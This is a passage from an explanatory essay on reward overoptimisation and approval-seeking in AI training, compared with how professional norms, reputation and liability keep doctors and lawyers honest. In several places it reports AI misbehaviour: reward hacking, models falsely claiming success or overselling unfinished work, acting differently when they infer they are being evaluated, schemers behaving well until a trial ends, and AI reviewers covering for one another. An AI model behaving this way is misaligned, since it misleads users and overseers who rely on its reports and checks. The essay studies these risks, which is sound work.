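| Heavy tail, independent of quality | about +0.7 | about +0.1 |
| Bell curve, at quality's expense | −0.62 | −1.15 |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors in the reward have heavy tails, some models could earn an arbitrarily high reward while doing no better work than before, even with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For example, if a model gives an answer with a score of 1,000 one time in 100, its average score rises by about 10 while its other 99 answers stay the same. The more extreme the score, the less often the model has to give such an answer, and the smaller the penalty. When the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, weakening the penalty raises quality without limit.

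Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of samples and by searching for text that would score unusually high. The scores looked light-tailed on the whole, which is reassuring. But the models were fairly small, and the researchers doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

### Reward that rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied what happens as a language model is optimised for ever higher scores. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimised language models against a small reward model and tracked the large one's score, which they treated as the true reward. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, even as the small model's score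 kept climbing.

They measured optimisation by the KL divergence, the same measure of drift that developers use in the penalty. For each answer the new model gives, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over all the answers. For choosing the best of n, the distance is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is about 1.8 for the best of 16 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. If d is the square root of this distance, the true reward R followed two formulas:

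- Best of n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In these formulas, α governs the early gains and β the later losses. For best-of-n sampling, the reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that d, or four times the KL distance. The decline is slower for reinforcement learning, where the gains disappear at a little over seven times the KL distance of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 outputs, and it later predicted results with up to 60,000.

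Larger reward models had smaller losses. A language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. This slightly supports Hanson's view that smarter agents are not worse, but the researchers tried only two sizes, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate the grader deliberately.

The "true" reward in these experiments was still a stand-in for raters' approval. The curves therefore show that a model can lose approval by pursuing a prediction of it too hard, but they leave out any mistakes that raters would miss. A language model is affected by both the gap between predicted and actual approval and the gap between approval and quality, while a doctor whose patients judge her directly is affected only by the second.

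Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that combining several reward models reduces overoptimization.

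Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of human judgement can support. If a developer has M comparisons between answers and allows a KL distance of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation adds little and risks doing harm. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues fitted the part of the formula that depends on M to experiments with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, again using a large reward model in place of people. They compare the process to picking from bell-curve draws with noisy judgements, much like the best-of-16 example.

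### Mistakes that reviewers miss

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute apply this concern to research. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of AI safety research and use it to assess whether the next system is safe to release. Much of this work has no clear criteria, and people make systematic errors in judging some of it. Training on human approval teaches agents to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

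Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent makes 100 mistakes. Reviewers catch 90% of the 80 plain ones and 10% of the 20 subtle ones, so they miss 26. If training then removes 90% of the plain mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones, 8 plain and 18 subtle mistakes remain. At the same catch rates, the share that reviewers miss rises from 26% to 65%, as the Institute's argument predicts, but the number they miss falls from 26 to 17.

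Concentrating the errors therefore does not make the research worse by itself. The number of missed mistakes rises only if training also creates subtle ones. In this example, training would have to turn about one in seven of the plain mistakes it removes into a subtle one. That is possible, since in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, accuracy barely changed while evaluators approved many more of the wrong answers.

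Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research also contains undetected errors, but they expect fewer than in research by agents. They think people's work is under less pressure to win approval. Reviewers are also more familiar with human mistakes. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model, which a person would be unlikely to do. Agents can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and some of it may rest on arguments that no human can follow.

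Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes. Suppose ten papers each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million, but if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is one in five.

The paper argues for these differences without measuring them, and some may be smaller than they seem. Human errors can be highly correlated too, as when most of Europe's physicians believed in bleeding. Reviewers may also learn to trust AI research less, and then the main harm would be slower progress. But to do that, they would need to know roughly how many mistakes they were missing. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science usually corrects its mistakes through later experiments, as physics did when it gave up the aether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. But an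 overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

### Stopping early

Developers limit training on approval because they know too much of it can do harm. Chang and colleagues put the reward model in the last stage partly to give their model less time to exploit it. DeepSeek used preference rewards in only the final 400 of 1,700 steps of R1's last stage of reinforcement learning (at most about 205,000 outputs, at 512 a step), because it found that more might lead the model to exploit flaws in the reward. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) left mathematics out of its training on human preferences after including it lowered a mathematics score by 2% in early experiments.

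These limits probably prevent much of the damage. But a developer can stop at the peak only by measuring something other than the reward. A test can do this in mathematics, but open-ended answers often have no such test. The Rufus-Air team found that its final training stage raised the model's win rates by 6 percentage points on hard prompts and 14 on creative writing. Another AI model judged the answers, so the gains in approval carried over to a different judge, but the result doesn't show whether the answers improved in ways that both judges would miss.

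Developers also rarely stop training permanently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes training on human feedback as a continuing process in which companies update their preference data and reward models. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the true reward. New judgements can correct the reward model's mistakes but not the raters' own, so many short rounds could still strongly push the model being trained towards mistakes that raters miss.

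### Selection in labour markets

Labour markets can also select strongly for approval. A famous surgeon may have outdone thousands of rivals, and a firm may promote only one employee in 16. If the firm promotes the one with the highest supervisor rating, and ratings correlate with output at 0.28, the winner will produce about half a standard deviation more than average. Ingratiation correlates with outcomes such as ratings at about 0.21, so the winner will also be nearly 0.4 standard deviations more ingratiating than average. Many rounds of promotion could therefore fill the top of a profession with people who are more skilled and more ingratiating than most.

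An employer who wants a more persuasive lawyer, however, can choose only from the people available. Even picking the best of all eight billion people on Earth would be a KL distance of only about 22 by the best-of-n formula. Each training step starts from the model that the previous step produced, and Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They warn that distances are not comparable across methods, because reinforcement learning moves further for the same gain. Still, training can build up a way of pleasing graders that no output of the original model would have shown.

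### Selection for real skill

Strong pressure can also produce a lot of skill. R1-Zero's accuracy on a competition mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over its 5.3 million graded outputs, and wrong answers received no accuracy reward, however persuasive they were.

Pressure for approval should have a similar effect early in training, when many answers contain mistakes that any rater can see. Once those mistakes are gone, further improvements in quality may be hard to make and hard for raters to notice, while a more confident tone is easy to produce and pleases raters immediately.

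## Which supports of professional work AI systems share

A doctor tempted to put pleasing a patient ahead of good medicine also has reasons to resist. She may take pride in her work, share her colleagues' low opinion of bad medicine, worry about her reputation and know that patients can sue. Pressure for approval does less harm to someone with such reasons, so it matters which of these reasons an AI system has.

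### Pride in work that nobody sees

The Zurich dentists who told a healthy man to leave his tooth alone had little reason to think anyone would check their advice. Steven Byrnes offers an explanation for such conduct in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*. He thinks people are born with a drive he calls Approval Reward. The brain rewards us when people we admire think well of us, just as it rewards eating when we are hungry. *Social drives 1*, from the same series, adds that the drive makes us want credit for helping our friends and idols and dread their blame.

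The drive is strongest face to face. If Zoe is watching you and looks pleased, you feel good. But Byrnes thinks the brain gives a similar reward when you imagine her approval. Someone saving for a car can feel proud months before she buys it, because she pictures her friends admiring her discipline. In the same way, people can take pride in following a norm when they are alone.

Byrnes doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce this pride. He imagines a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices it following the rules. He predicts that the robot will come to want her to notice it following them, which is different from wanting to follow them. The reward depends on what the owner sees, so the robot loses nothing by breaking a rule in secret. But a person's brain has access to that person's plans. If you plan to cheat Zoe, you can imagine her disgust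 even if she will never find out.

Training on approval usually works more like the button, because a reward model scores the answer it receives and cannot detect what the answer leaves out. Byrnes writes that nearly all reward functions in the research literature depend on outward behaviour, and that nobody knows how to build the kind humans have.

People clearly follow norms when no one is watching, but Byrnes's explanation for this is a hypothesis. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, he says that, as far as he knows, science has not yet identified the groups of neurons that would mark other people as friends or enemies. A reader objected that a wish for approval doesn't obviously explain why people punish those who break norms. In reply, Byrnes added to his explanation that people get angry with anyone who makes their lives worse, and that onlookers learn to treat anger as a sign of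 what a person values. Punishing a liar then becomes a way to show an admired friend that you value honesty.

The drive would also support whatever standards a person's friends and idols hold. Nearly everyone in the Gujarat audit trade expected false reports, so an auditor who invented a reading had little reason to feel ashamed. Physicians who bled their patients were presumably proud of it. If Byrnes is right, pride helps professionals meet their profession's standards, but it can't make those standards good.

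### What models learn from human text

Byrnes leaves open whether language models have something like this drive. They learn from text written by people, nearly all of whom have it, and he thinks the models' behaviour shows signs of it. He doesn't expect the most powerful AI to come from language models, so he takes no position on whether those signs would last as the models improve.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives optimists a more detailed argument. To predict the next line of a story, a model has to keep track of what the characters want and believe, so it learns to imitate many of them. Later training refines one character, the helpful assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is.

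Experiments with insecure code support the idea. Researchers trained a model to write code with security holes, and it began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Someone who secretly plants security holes is more likely than most people to be malicious. When researchers changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, the same training no longer had this broad effect. A decent programmer might write insecure code on request, for example for a lesson on security.

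If this account is right, rewarding a model for admitting that it hasn't finished a task might make it more like an honest colleague in general, even in work that nobody checks. But if raters reward a report that hides a failure, they may be teaching the model to play someone who hides failures. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their theory explains.

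In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes agrees that models which imitate people are not ruthless by default, but he expects the influence of imitation to fade. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To build up new sciences as humanity did, they would need a way to decide which ideas to keep, and he thinks only a process that selects for results could do this reliably. That selection would then shape their behaviour more and more, and human text would shape it less. A rule such as "it's bad to lie" would turn into "it's bad to get caught lying". *Foom & Doom 2* makes a similar prediction about AI that relies on reinforcement learning.

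A commenter responded optimistically that people also pursue results, and they invented science without losing their social instincts, so a model that starts by imitating people might keep those instincts too. Nobody has run the experiment in the sealed world, and neither side can cite anything very close to it.

Byrnes also claims that today's models owe almost all their abilities to imitation. That is harder to believe now that models have proved theorems no person had proved and reinforcement learning has made some of them much better at mathematics. But his worry remains, because if more of a model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning, his argument implies that the human influence may already be weakening.

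*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the theory of characters for the sake of argument but objects that the training text contains no examples of superintelligent AI. A model that became superintelligent would have to guess how its character would behave, and it might guess badly. This objection is weaker for ordinary professional work, because human text has many examples of conscientious lawyers and doctors. Even there, whatever conscience models pick up seems patchy, since Ryan Greenblatt's models often oversold unfinished work.

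### Norms in place of inspection

In 1963 the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why people expect more of doctors than of salesmen. A shopper who buys bad bread can go elsewhere next week, but most people are seriously ill too rarely to learn from experience, and their doctors know far more than they do about what a treatment will achieve. If patients could insure themselves against a treatment's failure, they would in effect pay only for results and would not need to judge the doctor. Without such insurance, they need some other assurance that the doctor is using her knowledge for their benefit, and Arrow thought professional ethics provided it. He described the obligation to give the best care as "part of the commodity the physician sells", although the buyer can't inspect it thoroughly.

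Some of these norms directly conflict with approval-seeking. Arrow noted that society relies on doctors to certify illnesses and injuries, and expects them to tell the truth even when a lie would please the patient. Doctors are also supposed to advise on further treatment without regard to their own income.

Arrow sought to explain why such norms exist but did not measure how well doctors kept them. He acknowledged that doctors might prescribe more expensive drugs or more frequent treatment to please their patients. He also thought the safest way for a doctor to honour the patient's trust was to give whatever treatment society considered best at the time, which in 1800 would have included bleeding.

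AI companies have written standards of conduct too. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, report that developers have largely settled on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as broad aims for their models. Honesty includes describing one's abilities accurately and expressing the right amount of uncertainty, so a model that reports an unfinished job as done breaks the standard.

OpenAI's Model Spec is much more detailed. Its February 2025 version sets out about 50 principles, including a "chain of command" for conflicting instructions, which puts the platform's first, then the developer's, then the user's. This ranking can put a business ahead of the person using the model, whereas a doctor's ethics put the patient first. In one of OpenAI's examples, a customer asks about a competitor's product and the assistant offers to describe the company's own. That is normal for a shop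 assistant, but someone the customer had hired to find the best deal would be betraying them by doing the same.

Developers measure how well models follow such standards mainly with tests, such as one that counts how often a model cheats on an impossible task. These tests catch real faults, but they cover work that somebody can check, and Arrow's norms matter most when the buyer can't check the work. Developers can partly solve this as the Zurich economists did, by posing as ordinary clients with a problem whose answer they already know.

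A disguised test works only if the model can't tell that it is a test. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents saying that it added certain labels to its code only when it was being evaluated. The model then added the labels when it could infer that it was being evaluated. A test of honesty could be misleading in the same way if a model behaves honestly only when it infers that it is being tested. But the experiment is also mildly encouraging, because the model picked up the habit from a written description of itself. A published standard of good conduct might therefore influence a model trained on it.

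### A record that follows the worker

A surgeon's reputation follows her from one hospital to the next, but a model's record covers only one version, which its developer may replace within months. The next version can behave quite differently. In Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5.5 made false claims of success about four times as often as GPT-5.4, so a customer who trusted it because of GPT-5.4's record would have been badly misinformed. Obstetricians are more consistent, since early differences between them last for many years.

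A model's reputation can form faster than a human professional's because thousands of customers can use the same version at once. Complaints that would take decades to build up against one surgeon can appear within days, as they did after an OpenAI update made GPT-4o more flattering. But reputation depends on what customers notice, so it can't do much about faults they miss.

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) notes that reputation works poorly when people do not deal with each other repeatedly, or when a seller has a monopoly. A business that uses the same model every day can learn how it usually behaves. Someone who asks it for legal advice once may have little but the developer's name to judge it by.

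A bad reputation also affects a model less directly than it affects a professional. A surgeon who cuts a corner knows that she may lose patients and standing, and she can weigh this when deciding what to do. When a model cuts a corner, the customer gets bad work and the developer may lose sales, but nothing happens to the model unless the developer retrains or withdraws it. Reputation can therefore improve a model's conduct only through its developer, who has the strongest reason to correct faults that customers complain about. An invented research result that nobody discovers does the developer no harm, so reputation gives developers less reason to look for such faults, though some may look anyway.

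### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Models, like medical students, learn partly from problems with known answers. AI systems share this support more fully than any of the others, since a model may attempt millions of such problems. This training clearly produces skill, but it is much less clear whether it also produces habits of honest work that last when nobody can check the answer. Even in people, skill does not guarantee honest advice, as some of the Zurich dentists showed.

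The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra illustrates the difficulty with imaginary objects called thneebs. Suppose every thneeb in a network's training pictures is red and has the same shape. Most people would expect a blue object of that shape to be a thneeb, but neural networks tend to go by colour and would probably choose a red object of another shape. Both rules fit every training picture, so training doesn't correct the network.

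Honesty can go wrong in the same way. The rules "give the true answer" and "give the answer the checker accepts" produce the same answer whenever the checker is right. They differ only when the checker is wrong or missing, which is when a client needs an honest expert. According to Cotra, optimists tend to expect training to produce the honest rule more easily than the other, and pessimists expect the reverse.

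The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this problem in a 2025 essay on whether AI could do research on AI alignment. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. Most experimental science has no single number to improve, but further experiments can test its claims. People can do little to evaluate what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and arguments about overall strategy, except think and argue. Experts have a good record of judging experimental science but disagree persistently about conceptual questions, so Carlsmith worries most about AI's work on those.

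People who can't judge a piece of work can sometimes judge how it came about. A reader who can't follow a textbook on string theory may trust it because she knows something about the physicists who wrote it. Carlsmith suggests that researchers rely on this more than they may realise, because they usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do good research and not just to impress them. They have less such evidence about AI. To get it, they would need to know how well a model's behaviour on tasks they can check predicts its behaviour on tasks they can't.

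Carlsmith treats that as an open question but is cautiously optimistic. He thinks AI could first do much of the research that experiments can check, including experiments on how to evaluate the rest. Companies also have a commercial reason to help solve the problem, since they want AI to propose business strategies and new products, which are hard to judge in advance. But he warns that the solutions may come too late, because AI may improve its own abilities faster than people learn to evaluate its work.

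Experiments so far show that conduct learned in one kind of task can spread to others, but the clearest examples are of bad conduct, such as the hostility that followed training on insecure code. Good conduct may spread just as easily. If so, developers need to be careful about the quality of their checks, because a model that learns to cheat on a test may also cheat in work that has no test.

Researchers could test whether good conduct learned in one field spreads to others. They might train a model on strictly checked mathematics, then ask it to write historical essays based on a private archive that its usual graders have never seen. If it invented fewer documents than it had before the training, that would be evidence that some honesty had carried over along with the skill.

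### Who pays when a model does bad work

Agency law, which covers people who act for others, requires an agent to be loyal to the person he acts for. Riedl and Desai give the example of a man whose client sends him to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. If he finds them for $9,000, he can't charge the client $10,000 and keep the difference. A person who breaks such duties may have to pay damages or face criminal penalties, but a court can't punish software in this way.

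In an example from Riedl and Desai, a shopper asks an AI agent for an item under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and chooses the more expensive one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. The shopper gets what he wanted within his budget and is probably satisfied, but a human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai propose that developers train models to be loyal to the user, and they expect that courts may look to agency law for guidance. Such training is still only a proposal, though, and the shopper can't complain about the cheaper offer because he never saw it.

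When the law does assign blame for an AI system's work, it holds a person or a company responsible. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the court fined the lawyers who had relied on ChatGPT, and their firm. Gabison and Xian describe other ways people or companies could be held liable. If a court treats an AI system as a defective product, the companies that supplied it can be liable even if they were careful. If the court treats the system's work as a service, liability usually depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care. A business might then be liable for choosing an unsuitable agent or supervising it badly. It might also be liable for the agent's mistakes, as an employer is for an employee's.

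Fear of a lawsuit can influence a doctor while she treats a patient, but a penalty on a developer changes a model's conduct only if the developer changes the model or restricts its use. This process may be slower, but it could reach further, because an improved version can replace every copy, while a judgment against one doctor leaves most others as they were. AI systems also seem to lose little by lacking the fear of lawsuits, since it appears to do little for the quality of hospital care. People rarely sue over injuries they don't know about, which is the main weakness of malpractice suits and would also limit suits against developers.

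### Two children who need advisers

Professionals usually know more than their clients, but a very capable AI system might know more than everyone who could advise its users. Two writers have compared such users to rich children and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Robin Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs agents to help manage a kingdom. He suspects the child would be better off with cleverer agents. Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it.

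| | Hanson's monarch | Cotra's heir |
|---|---|---|
| What the adult controls | Help with the child's wealth or kingdom | The company, the fortune and the child's upbringing |
| How the child chooses | Hanson doesn't say | Interviews and work trials, with no CVs or references |
| Other adults who can help | Hanson doesn't rule them out | None the child can trust |
| After a bad choice | Hanson expects limited losses | The child may be penniless by adulthood |

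Cotra compares a developer to an eight-year-old hiring someone to run a company. Some applicants are saints who want to help the child, some are sycophants who want to please the child in the short term, and some are schemers who want the company for themselves. A sycophant corresponds to a model that pursues only its raters' approval. If the child asks the applicants to explain their plans, a bad plan may sound best. The child could instead pick the applicant who makes the same decisions the child would make, but the company would soon fail. A trial period would favour whoever made the child happiest, and a schemer could behave well until it ended.

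Both writers could be right about the child they describe. Suppose an honest adviser gains the child $10 million, an equally skilled dishonest one takes $10 million, and the child has a 30% chance of picking an honest one. On average the child loses $4 million. If advisers were twice as skilled, both amounts would double and the average loss would be $8 million. Now suppose courts and other adults step in before a dishonest adviser can take more than $2 million. The child then gains $1.6 million on average with the original advisers and $4.6 million with the more skilled ones. More skilled advisers therefore help the child if this protection exists and hurt the child if it doesn't, although the chance of picking an honest one is 30% in both cases.

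This assumes that the protection keeps up with the advisers' skill. Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* gives examples of royal children for whom it failed. Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The ten-year-old Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. But a commenter noted that Armstrong had picked out the failures. Learning whether a child's ignorance made betrayal more likely would require comparing how often advisers deposed children and adults.

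Developers have some help that Cotra's heir lacks. Computers can check code and proofs, other models can review a model's work, and researchers have found patterns inside models that correspond to traits such as secrecy and sycophancy. Carlsmith adds that developers can learn a lot from AI that is only as good as the best human experts, whose work is much easier to judge than a superintelligence's. A developer is probably closer to a monarch with a competent court for much of the work that models do now, but is closer to the heir when a project is long and nobody has time to check it. When Greenblatt asked a second AI to review such work, the first AI's report often misled it.

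Those who check the work must be loyal as well as competent. Byrnes argues that human institutions work largely because nearly everyone in them, perhaps 99%, is inclined to follow norms and punish people who break them, so the honest majority can usually deal with the rest. If AI systems without that inclination take over much of the checking, adding more of them may not protect anyone, because they could have good reason to cover for one another. Byrnes expects AI systems to lack the inclination unless someone finds out how to give it to them. If someone does, he accepts that the pessimists' picture of these systems as a court full of traitors would be misleading.
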